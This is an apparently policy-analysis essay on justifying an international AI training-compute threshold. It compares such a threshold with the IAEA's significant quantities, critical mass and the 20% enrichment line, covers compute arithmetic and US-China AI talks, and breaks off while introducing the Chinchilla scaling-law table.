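# Justifying an AI compute threshold without an underlying physical constant

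## What a treaty threshold is and what has to justify it

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It measures that material in significant quantities, each the approximate amount for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. These figures are connected to physics through the critical mass, the smallest amount of a fissile material that sustains a chain reaction under stated conditions of shape, density and surroundings.

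Researchers and governments have proposed similar thresholds for artificial intelligence, measured in computing operations instead of kilograms. Under a compute threshold, a developer who wanted to train a model with more than a given number of operations would have to report it, ask for approval, or refrain. But no known law determines the number of operations at which a model becomes dangerous, so AI has no known equivalent of a critical mass. This raises the questions of what could justify any particular limit, and whether states that distrust each other could hold one another to it.

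### Where the talks stand

No binding international limit on training compute exists. The closest thing is the EU's AI Act, which binds 27 states, but its compute figure triggers duties for developers without forbidding any training. The United States and China have gone no further than a dialogue. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the new forum would meet by November (the Trump administration prefers the word "superintelligence" to "AI"). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, though US officials had announced plans for an incident line. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the agenda covered methods of testing advanced models before release, human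 judgment in command, and a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He did not mention limits on training. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent afterwards spoke of an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, this understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. A Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round of the dialogue, but in December Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*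 still described the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism as unclear.

### Counting compute

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that make it up, by repeatedly exposing it to data. A training run is one such process from the first adjustment to the finished model, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the run. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions and multiplications on numbers that computers store in a form of scientific notation. FLOP measures the total number of these operations, while FLOP/s measures how many a computer performs per second. People often confuse the two, partly because the plural "FLOPs" looks like "FLOP/s".

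Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give a simple conversion. An Nvidia A100, a chip that was standard for AI work a few years ago, has a rated speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If it ran at that speed for a week it would execute 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Its successor, the H100, is about three times as fast, at just under 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the same kind of arithmetic, and has become a common yardstick. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one H100, so that roughly three A100s make one H100-equivalent. (Only roughly, since chips also differ in memory and in how fast they exchange data.)

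Real runs fall well short of the rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The fraction that a run achieves is its utilisation, and 40% is a reasonable figure for a large one. So:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed × utilisation × seconds

For 10,000 H100-equivalents running for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40% utilisation:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

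Half as many chips would reach the same total in twice the time. A limit on FLOP and a limit on chips therefore restrict different things, and a regulator may want both. Heim and Koessler point out that US Executive Order 14110, since revoked, had one reporting rule for large training runs and another for merely possessing a computing cluster above a certain speed.

The formula does not specify which training to count. After the main run, or pre-training, developers refine a model with further training. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes the compute for this work, along with the compute spent on generating synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would leave further training out. They argue that fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of the pre-training compute, that downstream developers repeat it many times, and that the known scaling laws (fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error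 to its size, data and training compute) describe pre-training. The 1% figure is out of date, because developers have begun to put far more compute into reinforcement learning after pre-training. The same paper also cites estimates that improvements after pre-training, which its proposal would exclude from the count, can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute.

Heim and Koessler concede that there is no standard method for measuring compute, and think the exact details matter little while the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. That seems right for a duty to notify a regulator, but a ban needs a more precise method. Developers would have every reason to train just below the threshold, where a 20% disagreement about what to count would decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

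### Three jobs for a number

A number in an agreement can mark where danger begins, define what the parties may do, or serve as a verification target, which is the specific quantity or event that inspectors are there to detect. A single figure usually doesn't do all three, though people tend to assume it does.

Take a street with a speed limit of 50 km/h. Danger to pedestrians does not begin at 50. The chance that a collision kills someone rises with speed over the whole range, and people die at 30. The town council chose 50 because it seemed a tolerable trade between safety and getting anywhere, and because drivers can remember it. The police, meanwhile, may set their camera to fire at 56, since cameras and speedometers both err and a fine that collapses in court is no use to them. So the permitted speed is 50, the verification target is 56, and the danger has no threshold at all. Few people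 conclude that the speed limit is a sham. (Drivers do find out about the 56, and some of them start treating it as the limit.)

The IAEA's 8 kg threshold is the amount of missing plutonium that inspectors aim to detect. A state under safeguards may lawfully own tonnes of plutonium, as long as the inspectors can account for it.

Suppose that an agreement sets a permitted limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per training run, a figure taken from the revoked US order only for the arithmetic. Inspectors outside a data centre cannot see FLOP, so the agreement would have to translate this limit into quantities they might be able to verify. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists candidates that include the number of AI chips in use, their energy consumption and their location. At 40% utilisation, a state would need about 8,000 H100-equivalents to finish a forbidden run within a year,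 or about 2,600 if it could wait three years. The verification target might then be an undeclared stock of 8,000 chips or of 2,600, depending on how patient one thinks a cheat would be, or of fewer still if the other side wants warning before the run is finished. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that developers will be able to spread a run over several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, so that small sites need inspection as well as large ones.

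That leaves the place where danger begins, and for this the arithmetic offers nothing.

### What can stand behind a number

Some physical systems change abruptly at a particular value. Water at ordinary pressure freezes at 0 °C, and a chain reaction dies out below a critical mass. A rule about such a system can set its threshold at that value.

More often, the best available justification for a threshold is a measured correlation with harm. Many studies have shown that the risk of a crash rises with the alcohol in a driver's blood, but the curve has no sudden jump where a limit would obviously belong. Most American states set the limit at 0.08% and Germany sets it at 0.05%, based on much the same evidence. That evidence rules out a limit of 0.5%, which is close to a lethal concentration, but choosing between 0.05% and 0.08% requires a judgment about how much risk to accept to spare drivers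 inconvenience.

A number can also be justified by agreement alone. The right-hand side of the road is no better than the left, and drivers keep to one side because everyone else does. This is a convention, a rule people follow because they expect others to follow it, though another rule could have worked. These justifications can also be combined. For alcohol, the correlation narrows the range and a legislature picks a figure within it. Much of that figure's usefulness then comes from everybody knowing it.

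The argument that an AI model's training compute correlates with its risk has several steps. More training compute goes with lower prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability makes a model more harmful if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Compute is thus a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what a rule is meant to address. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, call compute a crude proxy for capabilities and an even cruder one for the risk of large-scale harm. They expect errors in both directions, with some big models harmless and some small ones dangerous. They therefore advise using a compute threshold as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and generally letting other evidence decide what a developer must do about them. They allow precautionary measures on the basis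 of compute alone if regulators can lift them later.

The argument for using compute as a filter is not enough to justify using it as a treaty limit, because a ban has worse consequences when it catches a harmless model. A filter only makes the developer fill in forms and run some tests, while a ban stops the model from being built. A government that suspects its rival of training such a model anyway will count going without one as a strategic loss.

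Heim and Koessler list six useful features of compute, and only one, that it tracks risk, is about harm. The others are mostly practical. Developers can calculate training compute easily and estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and reducing it to avoid a rule generally makes the model weaker. Compute also rises with cost, so the burden of regulation falls on rich companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board similarly argues that frontier AI needs huge amounts of compute, that large clusters are hard to hide, and that chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical things that a government can count and withhold. It adds that a single company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. These are good reasons to restrict and inspect compute, but they don't justify a particular threshold, because they would apply equally if models became dangerous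 at 10²⁴ FLOP or at 10²⁸.

The obvious alternative is a capability threshold, which applies to a model based on what it can do in tests, regardless of the compute used to train it. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, leaned this way at a Hong Kong forum covered by the Free Press Journal. He argued that restrictions should fall on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Capability is certainly more closely tied to harm than a count of operations is, but it is not obvious that tests reveal a discontinuity either. If a test of hacking skill has a hundred tasks, someone still has to decide whether the rule applies at 40 completed tasks or at 60. Capability is also harder to verify and predict than compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board observes that many properties of frontier models are difficult to verify directly, even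 for the people who built them. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the Hong Kong session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

### What an agreement loses without a constant

If AI offers no discontinuity, a limit has to rest on correlation and agreement. What does it lose?

Without an underlying physical constant, a compute threshold may lack a way of settling arguments between parties who do not trust each other. Physicists in hostile countries can measure the same critical mass and get the same answer. A threshold based on a correlation depends on someone's judgment about which harms matter and how much risk is too much, and each side can suspect that the other's judgment suits its own industry. Washington and Beijing have plenty of room for that suspicion because they already fight over access to compute. Global Times'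 *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) recounts that three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

A compute threshold may also need to change over time, whereas the critical mass of plutonium, under the same conditions, is what it was in 1945. Algorithmic progress (improvement in methods) lowers the compute needed for a given capability, which is a reason to lower the threshold. Heim and Koessler also give reasons to raise it, for instance if experience shows that the models above it pose little risk. Each change would require another negotiation, and a party could walk away.

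A violation of a compute threshold is also less clearly dangerous than a violation of a nuclear one. If a state diverts enough plutonium for a bomb, its neighbours know what the threat is, but a model trained with 10% more compute than the limit allows will be very similar to one trained with 10% less. Governments may struggle to justify a forceful response to such a small difference, and a state that expects this has less reason to stay below the limit.

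The lack of an underlying physical constant does not obviously make a compute threshold harder to verify. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data-centre computation today, but could after about five years of serious effort. Experts cited by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about verification built into chips, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. But these disagreements are about hardware, secrecy and access. Inspectors would need the same instruments to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP whether the figure was derived from theory or chosen arbitrarily.

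All of these losses are relative to the nuclear case, and they are only as large as the part that physics really plays there.

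## What critical mass fixes in the IAEA's significant quantities, and what it leaves to policy

Critical mass is a physical threshold, but its value in kilograms varies, and the IAEA did not derive its significant quantities from critical mass alone.

### How a chain reaction sustains itself

A chain reaction starts when a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 and splits it. The split, called fission, releases energy and two or three new neutrons. Some of these escape from the material, other nuclei absorb some without splitting, and the rest cause further fissions. Physicists write k for the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another.

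Suppose k is 0.9. A population of 1,000 neutrons shrinks to 900 in the next generation and 810 in the one after, and by the hundredth there is almost certainly nothing left. If k is 1.1, the same 1,000 neutrons become about 14 million over the same hundred generations. One can also ask how many fissions a single fission leads to in total, counting itself. For k below one the average is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

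which is 10 when k is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. At k = 1 the sum has no finite value. So there is a sharp change at exactly one, and it doesn't depend on anybody's opinion about how much risk is tolerable.

Mass matters because neutrons escape through the surface of a lump but cause fissions throughout its volume. A ball with twice the radius has four times the surface area and eight times the volume, so a smaller share of its neutrons escapes and k is higher. A ball of a given material reaches k = 1 at one particular size, and its mass at that size is the critical mass.

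However, critical mass depends on the material's shape, density and surroundings. Neutrons escape more easily from a flat or thin shape than from a ball, which is why plants that handle fissile solutions often keep them in narrow vessels. In denser material, a neutron is more likely to hit a nucleus on its way out, and the critical mass of a sphere is inversely proportional to the square of its density. Some surrounding materials, including water, reflect escaping neutrons back, so a lump that is safely below critical mass in air may not be safe in a flooded room.

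Critical mass also depends heavily on composition. Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, which does not sustain an explosive chain reaction, and enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. In an example from *Significant Quantities Rant* (Dalnoki-Veress, Lewis and Pomper, 2012), uranium inside a shell that reflects neutrons has a critical mass of 28 kg at 90% enrichment and about 400 kg at 20%.

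### Why the significant quantities are not critical masses

Textbooks usually quote the critical mass of a bare sphere, a solid ball at normal density with nothing around it. This is about 10 kg for plutonium-239 and about 50 kg for uranium-235. The IAEA's significant quantities (SQs) of 8 kg and 25 kg are about 80% and 50% of these values, so the agency cannot have derived the SQs by scaling both bare-sphere values by the same factor.

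In *IAEA Safeguards*, a booklet for general readers, the IAEA (1983) describes its figures as larger than the minimum critical mass for an explosive chain reaction. Both comparisons are right, because the bare sphere is only one set of conditions and less material is enough under others. Deriving an SQ from a critical mass therefore requires choosing which conditions to assume, which amounts to deciding how skilled the bomb-maker is.

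The 28 kg of 90% uranium in the example above contains 25 kg of uranium-235, which is one SQ. Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues attribute this match to coincidence. They explain that a panel of experts recommended the 25 kg figure to the IAEA. They knew the panel had allowed for material lost in processing, but had seen no further discussion of what sort of device it had in mind.

The SQ also stops matching the critical mass at lower enrichments. The IAEA counts 25 kg of contained uranium-235 as one SQ in any uranium enriched to 20% or more. At 20% that comes to 125 kg of uranium, less than a third of the 400 kg critical mass. An SQ based on critical mass would rise steadily as enrichment fell. The IAEA uses one figure for the whole range, presumably because inspectors and plant operators find that easier to work with (and it errs on the side of caution at the low end).

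Plutonium is a similar case. Bomb-makers prefer plutonium that has spent only a short time in a reactor, because it contains less of the isotopes that make a weapon unreliable, but the IAEA applies the same 8 kg to almost all grades. It exempts only plutonium containing 80% or more plutonium-238. *Plutonium Isotopics*, a paper by the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, calls this "a policy position". The IAEA takes it because someone could in theory build an explosive from any grade. The paper favours stricter safeguards for the grades that someone diverting material would most want.

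### Where 8 kg and 25 kg came from

The IAEA cites an October 1967 United Nations report on the effects of the possible use of nuclear weapons as the source of its "threshold amounts" for a single explosive device. These were 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of very highly enriched uranium and 8 kg of uranium-233, a rarer material that reactors can make from thorium. The amounts include the metal unavoidably lost in making the device.

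Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, discuss the allowance for losses in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995). They write that government spokesmen since Nagasaki had typically given 5 or 6 kg of plutonium as the minimum for a simple first bomb, and that the IAEA's 8 kg is that amount plus losses. If this is right, between a quarter and three-eighths of the SQ covers material lost in making the bomb. Those losses vary between workshops and change with practice and equipment.

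The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, obliged every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. The model agreement that the IAEA's board approved for this purpose gave the objective as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but it did not quantify "significant" or "timely".

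The IAEA gave that job to a committee of technical experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI). According to Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and submitted its values in 1977. The values covered the significant quantity, the time within which inspectors should notice a loss, the probability that they notice it, and the probability of a false alarm. SAGSI described them as provisional guidelines for planning and judging inspections, and explicitly not as requirements. The IAEA accepted them on those terms.

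For plutonium and highly enriched uranium, the SQs came out at the same weights as the 1967 threshold amounts. (The composition shifted slightly. The threshold amount was 25 kg of nearly pure uranium-235, and the SQ is 25 kg of uranium-235 at whatever dilution down to 20%.)

The IAEA wrote in 1983 that the detection parameters "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", and choosing them takes both policy and technical judgment.

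For detection time, SAGSI started from an estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a weapon, which was seven to ten days for plutonium already in metallic form. Taken literally, this would require a complete stocktaking about once a week. But a proper stocktaking means shutting the plant down and cleaning out the equipment, which often takes more than ten days, leaving no time for production. The IAEA thought four shutdowns a year the practical maximum and noted that most operators would object to more than one or two. It made up some of the difference with cameras, seals and partial inventories, and set its goal for plutonium at two to three weeks. Its later goal is one month for fresh plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Cochran accepts the estimate of seven to ten days for metal and finds it puzzling that the goal is so much longer.

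### Targets that follow the instruments

The SQ is the IAEA's standard detection goal, but inspectors aim to detect much less than one SQ in some places and settle for more than one in others, depending mostly on what they can measure.

Research reactor fuel comes in separate assemblies that an inspector can count. According to the IAEA's booklet, a typical assembly held no more than 400 grams of highly enriched uranium, less than a sixtieth of a significant quantity, and the goal was to notice if a single one was missing. The goal was this strict because an exact count takes no more work than an approximate one, not because the IAEA thought 400 grams was enough for a bomb.

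Plants that handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, are harder to check. Inspectors there must weigh and sample the material, and in 1983 their errors came to about 1% of the amount measured. At a plant processing 800 kg of plutonium a year, the uncertainty would be around 8 kg, or one SQ, even if nothing were missing. The IAEA thought it unreasonable to set a target that nobody could technically meet. At a few plants that processed low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20% uranium-235, it accepted a goal of up to five SQs, or 375 kg of contained uranium-235 at 75 kg per SQ.

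It had a fair argument for doing so, because a state that diverted low-enriched uranium would still have to enrich it further or use it in a reactor to make plutonium, which would give inspectors another chance to notice. The booklet nonetheless calls the situation "not entirely satisfactory".

Political acceptability also limited the targets. In principle, a state could take less than one SQ from each of many facilities and combine the amounts. The IAEA judged this strategy unattractive because so many people would have to take part. It added that governments would never accept inspections intrusive enough to guard against it.

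### The dispute over an eightfold cut

In the summer of 1994 German police seized several small consignments of nuclear material, apparently smuggled from Russia. Newspapers reported how far each fell short of a bomb, and put a bomb's worth of plutonium at anywhere from under 6 kg to 10 kg. That August the NRDC wrote to Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, asking the agency to cut the significant quantities to 1 kg for plutonium and 3 kg for uranium-235, about an eighth of the existing values.

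Cochran and Paine argued that 8 kg was too high an estimate of what a bomb requires. American designers had known since around 1950 how to use far less, and much of that knowledge had since become public. The IAEA acknowledged in its 1983 booklet that sophisticated techniques could reduce the amount, but treated these as special cases open only to the existing nuclear powers. Cochran and Paine objected that safeguards also cover Japan and Germany, which are technically advanced. They added that a significant quantity should be well below the amount needed for one weapon, because a state may take material from more than one place. They also thought it imprudent to raise the figure to allow for losses, since much of the "lost" material is recoverable.

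They illustrated the effect of a smaller significant quantity (SQ) with an imaginary fuel plant where about 15 kg of plutonium a year gets stuck in the pipes and machinery, and operators can measure this residue to within 10%. After five years, the residue is 75 kg and the uncertainty is 7.5 kg. With an SQ of 8 kg, the IAEA becomes seriously concerned only at that point. With an SQ of 1 kg, the uncertainty exceeds the SQ within the first year, and the agency would have to ask for a shutdown and clean-out straight away.

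In the IAEA's first public response, its spokesman, David Kyd, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the agency had known for some time that the estimates were too high. "We are in the hands of our member states," he said in the article, which Cochran and Paine reprint. "They set the benchmarks." The members preferred the higher figures partly because of cost. The agency had 200 inspectors for about 1,000 facilities and spent $68 million a year on inspections, which Kyd thought could easily double under tighter limits.

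Outside experts disagreed more about what to do than about the physics. Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the US government on nuclear arms, wanted the plutonium figure lowered to 4 kg or less. William Quirk of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory thought lowering it, whether to 4, 2 or 1 kg, probably made sense if it was economically feasible. An executive at the American arm of British Nuclear Fuels, which separated plutonium from spent fuel, said the real aim of lowering the figure was to shut down her industry.

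Carson Mark, who had headed weapons design at Los Alamos for two decades, objected most vehemently. He agreed that sophisticated designers could manage with less material but doubted that terrorists could, and he called the announcement of a lower standard a "self-deluding mistake". He and the NRDC largely had different adversaries in mind. His objection is reasonable as a comment on the smuggling scare, but it is less persuasive as a defence of the SQ, because the IAEA's safeguards exist to detect diversion by governments, which can hire sophisticated designers.

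The formal reply came in September from B. Pellaud, the deputy director general in charge of safeguards. He confirmed that the values came from analyses more than 25 years old. He wrote that the agency had reviewed the values repeatedly since then, each time weighing the mass of material, its isotopic make-up, the availability of weapons technology and the cost of safeguards, and had never found sufficient reason to change them. He added that detection is a continuum, not a step function, because inspectors have some chance of detecting the loss of any amount.

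The last point is correct, and a simplified calculation shows what it means in practice. Assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve, and that inspectors set their alarm to go off falsely 5% of the time and to catch a loss of 8 kg 95% of the time, which are about the goals given in the IAEA's booklet. The alarm threshold is then an apparent loss of 4 kg, and the chances of catching a real loss are as follows.

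| Plutonium actually missing | Chance that the alarm goes off |
|---|---|
| 8 kg | 95% |
| 4 kg | 50% |
| 2 kg | about 21% |
| 1 kg | about 11% |
| none | 5% |

The chance of detection doesn't jump at 8 kg. To get a 95% chance at 1 kg with the same rate of false alarms, the measurement errors would have to be eight times smaller. This continuum is a good answer to anyone who thinks inspectors can't detect diversions below one SQ, but it doesn't answer the NRDC's complaint, because if 4 kg is enough for a weapon, a state in this example has an even chance of diverting that much undetected.

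Pellaud's list of factors includes the cost of inspections, which has no bearing on how much plutonium a bomb needs. If cost helped to keep the SQ at 8 kg, the figure is partly a budget decision. That may well have been sensible, but the official definition of the SQ refers only to the material, the possibility of making a nuclear explosive and the losses in manufacture.

American agencies use different figures for the same materials. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) reports that the US Department of Energy uses an SQ of 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. According to Cochran and Paine, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian sites, applied its strictest security rules starting at 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of uranium-235.

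| Figure | Plutonium | Uranium-235 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare-sphere critical mass | about 10 kg | about 50 kg | physical value under one set of conditions |
| IAEA significant quantity | 8 kg | 25 kg | detecting diversion by a state |
| US Department of Energy SQ | 4 kg | – | similar, with different assumptions about the adversary |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 2 kg | 5 kg | strictest security at licensed sites |
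| NRDC proposal | 1 kg | 3 kg | detecting diversion by a technically advanced state |

### Provisional values that stayed

Pellaud told the NRDC that the IAEA was studying changes to its parameters as part of a larger reform, with proposals due before its board in March 1995, but the SQs stayed the same. Marvin Miller, an American safeguards specialist, had already argued in 1990 that the agency could not meet its own goals at large plutonium plants. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* revisited his argument some fifteen years later and found the goals unchanged, though the IAEA no longer applied them universally. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary, which Moore quotes, still lists SQs of 8 kg and 25 kg, the values SAGSI offered as provisional in 1977.

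Moore thinks the obstacle to changing the significant quantity (SQ) is practical. The SQ determines how often inspectors must visit, so cutting the plutonium figure from 8 kg to 4 kg would require inspections about twice as often. The IAEA is chronically short of money and its members would have to pay for the extra inspections, which makes any change politically charged. He thinks governments should recognise the possible gap between the SQ and the amount needed for a real bomb, and keep it under review.

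Dalnoki-Veress and colleagues find the NRDC's case for lower values convincing, at least in some contexts, but still defend using the SQ. They argue that it is the internationally agreed standard and gives people a common reference point regardless of what a particular state or group knows about bomb design. Governments that use the same figure can compare their accounts even if the figure is slightly wrong.

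### The 20% enrichment line

The IAEA classes uranium enriched to 20% or more as highly enriched and "direct-use", meaning it could go into a weapon as it is. Uranium below 20% is low-enriched and "indirect-use", meaning a state would first have to enrich it further or put it through a reactor. Enrichment does have a discontinuity, which makes the 20% line look more like a law of nature than the 8 kg figure does, but the discontinuity is not at 20%.

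Below about 6% enrichment, no amount of uranium can sustain an explosive chain reaction, because the uranium-238 absorbs too many neutrons. (Reactors run on 3 to 5% fuel by slowing the neutrons down, which makes the reaction too slow for a nuclear explosion.) Just above 6%, a critical mass exists but is enormous, and it shrinks steadily as enrichment rises. The enrichment at which a weapon becomes practical is a matter of engineering judgment.

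The 20% line dates from 1954. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in 1953, President Eisenhower had offered to share civilian nuclear technology, and the US Atomic Energy Commission had to decide what fuel to export with American research reactors. Government policy required the fuel to be "of less than weapons grade", but that phrase had no official definition. Lawrence Hafstad, the commission's director of reactor development, proposed one in a memorandum. Brown and Glaser reconstruct his reasoning in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*.

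The Los Alamos weapons laboratory had advised Hafstad that uranium enriched to 10% was not suitable for any practical weapon, and he considered it "safe in any quantity". A weapon from 20% uranium would "require the utmost ingenuity" but was not ruled out. He still recommended exports up to 20%, because a reactor built for 20% fuel would cost little more than American reactors, which used uranium enriched to over 90%, and would be almost as useful. To offset the added risk, he proposed limiting each country's holdings of uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% to an amount low enough to keep a weapon practically out of reach.

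The original rule combined a cap with a 20% limit, and only the 20% limit survived. Hafstad had expected customers to want very small reactors, but American firms sold larger ones, and refuelling just one could strain the cap. In 1958 the United States also dropped the 20% limit and began to export weapon-grade uranium, almost 18 tonnes of it by 1978. India's nuclear test in 1974 led the US government to revive the 20% limit for reactor fuel. Brown and Glaser found no sign that anyone considered reviving the cap.

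The 20% enrichment limit was a compromise between safety and reactor performance, but over 25 years it came to look like a scientific finding about uranium. By 1980 an international study of the fuel cycle described 20% as "internationally recognized to be a fully adequate isotopic barrier" to weapons use. Hafstad's memorandum doesn't support that description. He thought 20% acceptable in limited amounts, and Brown and Glaser point out that his analysis is not entirely consistent with the IAEA's classification of everything below 20% as indirect-use.

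A separate argument supports a limit near 20%. Fuel with less uranium-235 contains more uranium-238, some of which turns into plutonium while the reactor runs, so lower enrichment reduces the danger from the fresh uranium but increases the danger from plutonium in the spent fuel. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, examines the choice of just under 20% by considering both. But this too means finding the best balance between two risks, and the analysis is specific to research reactors.

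The matter seemed academic while few people used uranium enriched to between 10% and 20%. Many designers of small reactors now want this material, called high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), preferably at 19.75%. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024), in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium*, warned that a single such reactor might hold hundreds or thousands of kilograms. They argued from open sources that uranium enriched above about 12% could serve in a practical weapon. They cited Carson Mark, who had opposed lower SQs for plutonium and uranium, and who told Congress in 1984 that uranium was usable in weapons down to 10%. They asked for a new study by the US weapons laboratories and, on the information available, proposed a limit of 10 to 12% for power-reactor fuel.

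The American Nuclear Society, which has more than 10,000 members, objected in an open letter to the editor of *Science*, which had published the article. The society was "unconvinced" that the fuel could lead to a surge in proliferation (ExchangeMonitor, *ANS blasts Science over weaponizable HALEU story*, 2024). Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, also found the warning unconvincing in several respects. They objected that Kemp and his co-authors had almost completely dismissed the harm a lower limit would do to nuclear technology. In their view, the right limit allows useful peaceful applications while keeping the risk of proliferation acceptable.

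The two sides are closer than they sound, since neither claims that a physical constant sets the limit at 12% or 20%. Kemp and colleagues call for a "technically justified" limit, but they defend 10 to 12% as a reasonable balance of risks and benefits, and they cite the modest economic consequences for reactor builders. They and their critics disagree about how hard the weapon would be to make and how much a lower limit would hurt.

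More evidence could reduce the disagreement, and both sides asked for it. The NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear warheads, noted that all the published contributions recommended an official evaluation of the risk. In January 2025 its head announced plans to commission a study from the National Academies. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025), from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), said the study was likely to go ahead despite the change of administration. The IPFM is a group of independent experts, and one of its founders co-wrote the *Science* article. The study could narrow the estimate of where a weapon becomes practical, but it could not settle how large a margin to keep below that point or how much reactor performance to give up for it.

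It might also restore the missing half of Hafstad's rule, the limit on quantity. *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium* points out that neither American nor international rules ever place HALEU in the highest security category, no matter how much of it a site holds. Such a limit would fit the physics better than enrichment alone, because whether a lump of 19.75% uranium can go critical depends on its size.

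Physics rules out some thresholds. A rule would be wrong if it treated 4% enriched reactor fuel as ready bomb material or 90% enriched uranium as harmless. An SQ of a few grams of plutonium would be far less than a bomb needs, and an SQ of 50 kg would be enough for several bombs. Between those extremes, qualified people have defended 10%, 12% and 20% for enrichment, and 1, 4 and 8 kg for plutonium, so governments had to choose. Training compute has no known discontinuity, so governments would have to choose a compute threshold without even these outer bounds from physics.

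## Why scaling laws do not yield a critical amount of compute

Scaling laws are the natural place to look for a critical point in training, because they describe the most regular relationship researchers have found between compute and the resulting model.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

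### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. They fitted the losses with this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from having a model of limited size, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from limited training. A, B, a and b are positive constants that come from the fit. Training compute in FLOP, C, is approximately

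C = 6ND

because each token costs about two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

On the strength of this work the team built Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that beat one four times its size trained with the same compute. The constants they published for the formula, however, turned out to fit their own data badly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of the original graphs and fitted the formula again. The original fitting software had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and the paper had also rounded the exponents too coarsely. The corrected version is

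L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

### What ten times more compute buys

With C fixed, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens, since ND = C/6. The best split is the one where moving a little compute from one to the other no longer lowers the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

aA/Nᵃ = bB/Dᵇ

So at the best split the two extra losses stay in the same ratio to each other whatever the budget, and therefore shrink at the same rate. Combining this with ND = C/6, the best N grows in proportion to C raised to the power b/(a + b), which is 0.51, and the best D in proportion to C raised to the power a/(a + b), which is 0.49. Putting these back into the formula gives

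L − E = K/C⁰·¹⁷⁸

where K is a constant and the exponent is ab/(a + b). L − E is the reducible loss, the part that more training can remove.

| Training compute | Best model size | Tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
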